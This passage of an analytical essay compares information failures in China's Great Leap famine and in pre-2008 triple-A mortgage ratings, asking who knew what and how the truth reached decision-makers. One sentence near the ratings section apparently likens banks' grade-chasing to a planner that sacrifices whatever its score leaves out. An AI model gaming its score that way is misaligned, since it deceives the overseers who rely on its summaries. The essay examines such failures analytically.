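He and Wu emphasise local officials' fear of punishment. The party punished hundreds of thousands of "rightists" in 1957 and 1958, including many local officials. Counties with more victims were later more likely to announce record yields in the national press and to take too much grain. The estimated effect on deaths is modest. Increasing the number of victims in a county from 55 to 226 raises the predicted death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand.

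### Who knew

Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, and provincial officials decided how much to return to hungry villages. Fan and colleagues use these decisions to infer what each group knew. In 1959 and 1960, officials in provinces with worse famine returned more grain to the countryside, which suggests they knew about it. Beijing did not start taking less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. By then, according to the paper's estimates, about 15 million people had died.

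Local officials had good reasons to keep quiet. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false harvest reports in a letter to Mao, and Mao purged him. Even that letter did not mention famine. According to Zhou, officials in Guizhou confiscated about 100 letters of complaint. One, addressed to Mao, described mass starvation and exaggerated harvests, and its author was sentenced to hard labour.

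But some warnings reached the top leaders. Zhou found a report from the Central Committee's General Office, dated 25 April 1958, that described severe food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. Later that year, Mao read a report that blamed corrupt local officials for the deaths of nearly 24,000 people in part of Yunnan, and he praised the province for learning its lesson. Zhou concludes that the leaders knew how much people were suffering and considered it necessary. *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, by the historian Frank Dikötter, likewise argues that Mao knew about the suffering when, in March 1959, he ordered the party to take up to a third of all grain.

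Fan and colleagues' method can't settle whether Beijing knew, because it assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known. A leader who knew and did not care would have made the same demands. The reduction in planting is better evidence of ignorance, since even a leader willing to let peasants die would have wanted grain for cities and exports. The most plausible reading is that Mao knew people were starving in many places but greatly overestimated how much grain the country had, so he could treat each report of hunger as a local failure. When a few officials reported shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to solve the problem themselves. Months later, the officials reported that it was under control, although it had become worse.

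### Sen's argument about a free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press reports hunger without waiting for officials to admit it, and a government that faces elections and an opposition has a strong reason to respond. Sen contrasted China with India, which has had serious food shortages since independence but no famine on the scale of China's.

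The argument applies whether Beijing's leaders were ignorant or indifferent. Newspapers could have informed them, and voters could have removed them if they knew but did not care. A press without elections would have helped only if the leaders were ignorant.

The main criticism is that democracy doesn't always prevent famine and does little about chronic hunger. The political scientist Olivier Rubin points to food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though it is disputable whether these were famines in functioning democracies. Sen himself stressed the problem of chronic hunger. In 1989, he and Jean Drèze calculated that India, in normal times, had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate. Eight years of these extra deaths exceeded their estimate of the death toll of the Chinese famine. Journalists could report the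 deaths freely, but a death rate that stays high every year is less likely to become news or bring down a government.

### Triple-A mortgage securities

A free press also did not prevent American credit ratings from failing before 2008. Banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. They divided these rights into layers, called *tranches*. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only after the layers below it had lost everything. A rating agency then estimated the risk of each layer and summarised it as a grade, with triple-A the highest.

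The grade depended heavily on how likely the loans were to default together. In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The top layer loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent and 10% if the bonds always default together, even though each bond is equally risky in both cases.

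The effect is much larger in a bigger pool. Suppose each of 100 loans has a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and the lower layers can absorb 20 defaults. The table shows the risk to the top layer with a one in ten chance of a housing slump that affects every loan.

| Default rate in normal times | Default rate in a slump | Chance that the top layer loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | About 1 in 50 million |
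| 4% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 32% | 9.9% |

The average default rate is 5% in every row, so an agency could estimate each loan's risk correctly and still be completely wrong about the top layer. Records from years of rising house prices would contain little evidence about the slump. Banks made the problem worse by pooling the riskier layers of many securities and dividing them again into new layers, some of them rated triple-A. Coval and colleagues showed that this second round greatly magnifies small errors in the original estimates.

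The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, a major credit rating agency, had put little weight on the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A Senate investigation found that more than 90% of the triple-A ratings on 2006 and 2007 securities backed by subprime loans, which went to riskier borrowers, were later cut to junk.

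A security can be downgraded without losing money, because a rating is an opinion about risk. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that triple-A mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost an average of 2.3% of their value to defaults by 2013. That loss is bad for an investment sold as almost riskless, but much smaller than the downgrades suggest. Much of the wider damage came from panic, because banks had borrowed heavily against these securities and nobody knew which ones were sound.

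The FBI warned publicly of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud as early as 2004. Clayton Holdings, which checked samples of loans for banks, found that 28% of the loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007 fell short of the required standards without good reason. The banks accepted 39% of those anyway. Clayton's former president told the inquiry that the firm had offered its findings to the rating agencies, but none of them used the data. The banks that issued the securities also paid for the ratings, so a stricter agency risked losing business to its competitors.

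The banks could also design each pool to get the best grade at the lowest cost, which gave them a reason to sacrifice whatever the grade did not measure, much as a planner sacrifices attributes that its score leaves out. This could happen without the deliberately rigged pools that Arora and colleagues proved could be undetectable, and without everyone in the industry knowing the truth. Fan and colleagues cite research which found that most Wall Street employees who worked on these securities were buying homes for themselves at the peak of the bubble, not selling them, so they apparently believed their own summaries.

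### How the truth reached the reports

Both disasters were obvious to the people living through them and easy to describe. Villagers knew they were starving, and borrowers knew when they could not pay. In late 1960, after learning of mass deaths in Xinyang, a district of Henan, Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Early in 1961, Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months in his home province and learned how false the harvest figures were. The government then imported grain and reversed most of its policies.

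Ordinary payment records showed that borrowers were starting to miss mortgage payments in large numbers, and in July 2007 the rating agencies downgraded hundreds of securities. False harvest reports and inflated loan ratings could not make up for the missing grain or the missed payments.

Historians can study only the disasters that somebody uncovered, so these cases can't show how often a catastrophe stays hidden for good. They show that a catastrophe can kill millions of people before it appears in the summaries that decision-makers trust. Neither disaster was hidden from everyone, and in both cases a witness with no special training could have written a true sentence that exposed part of it.
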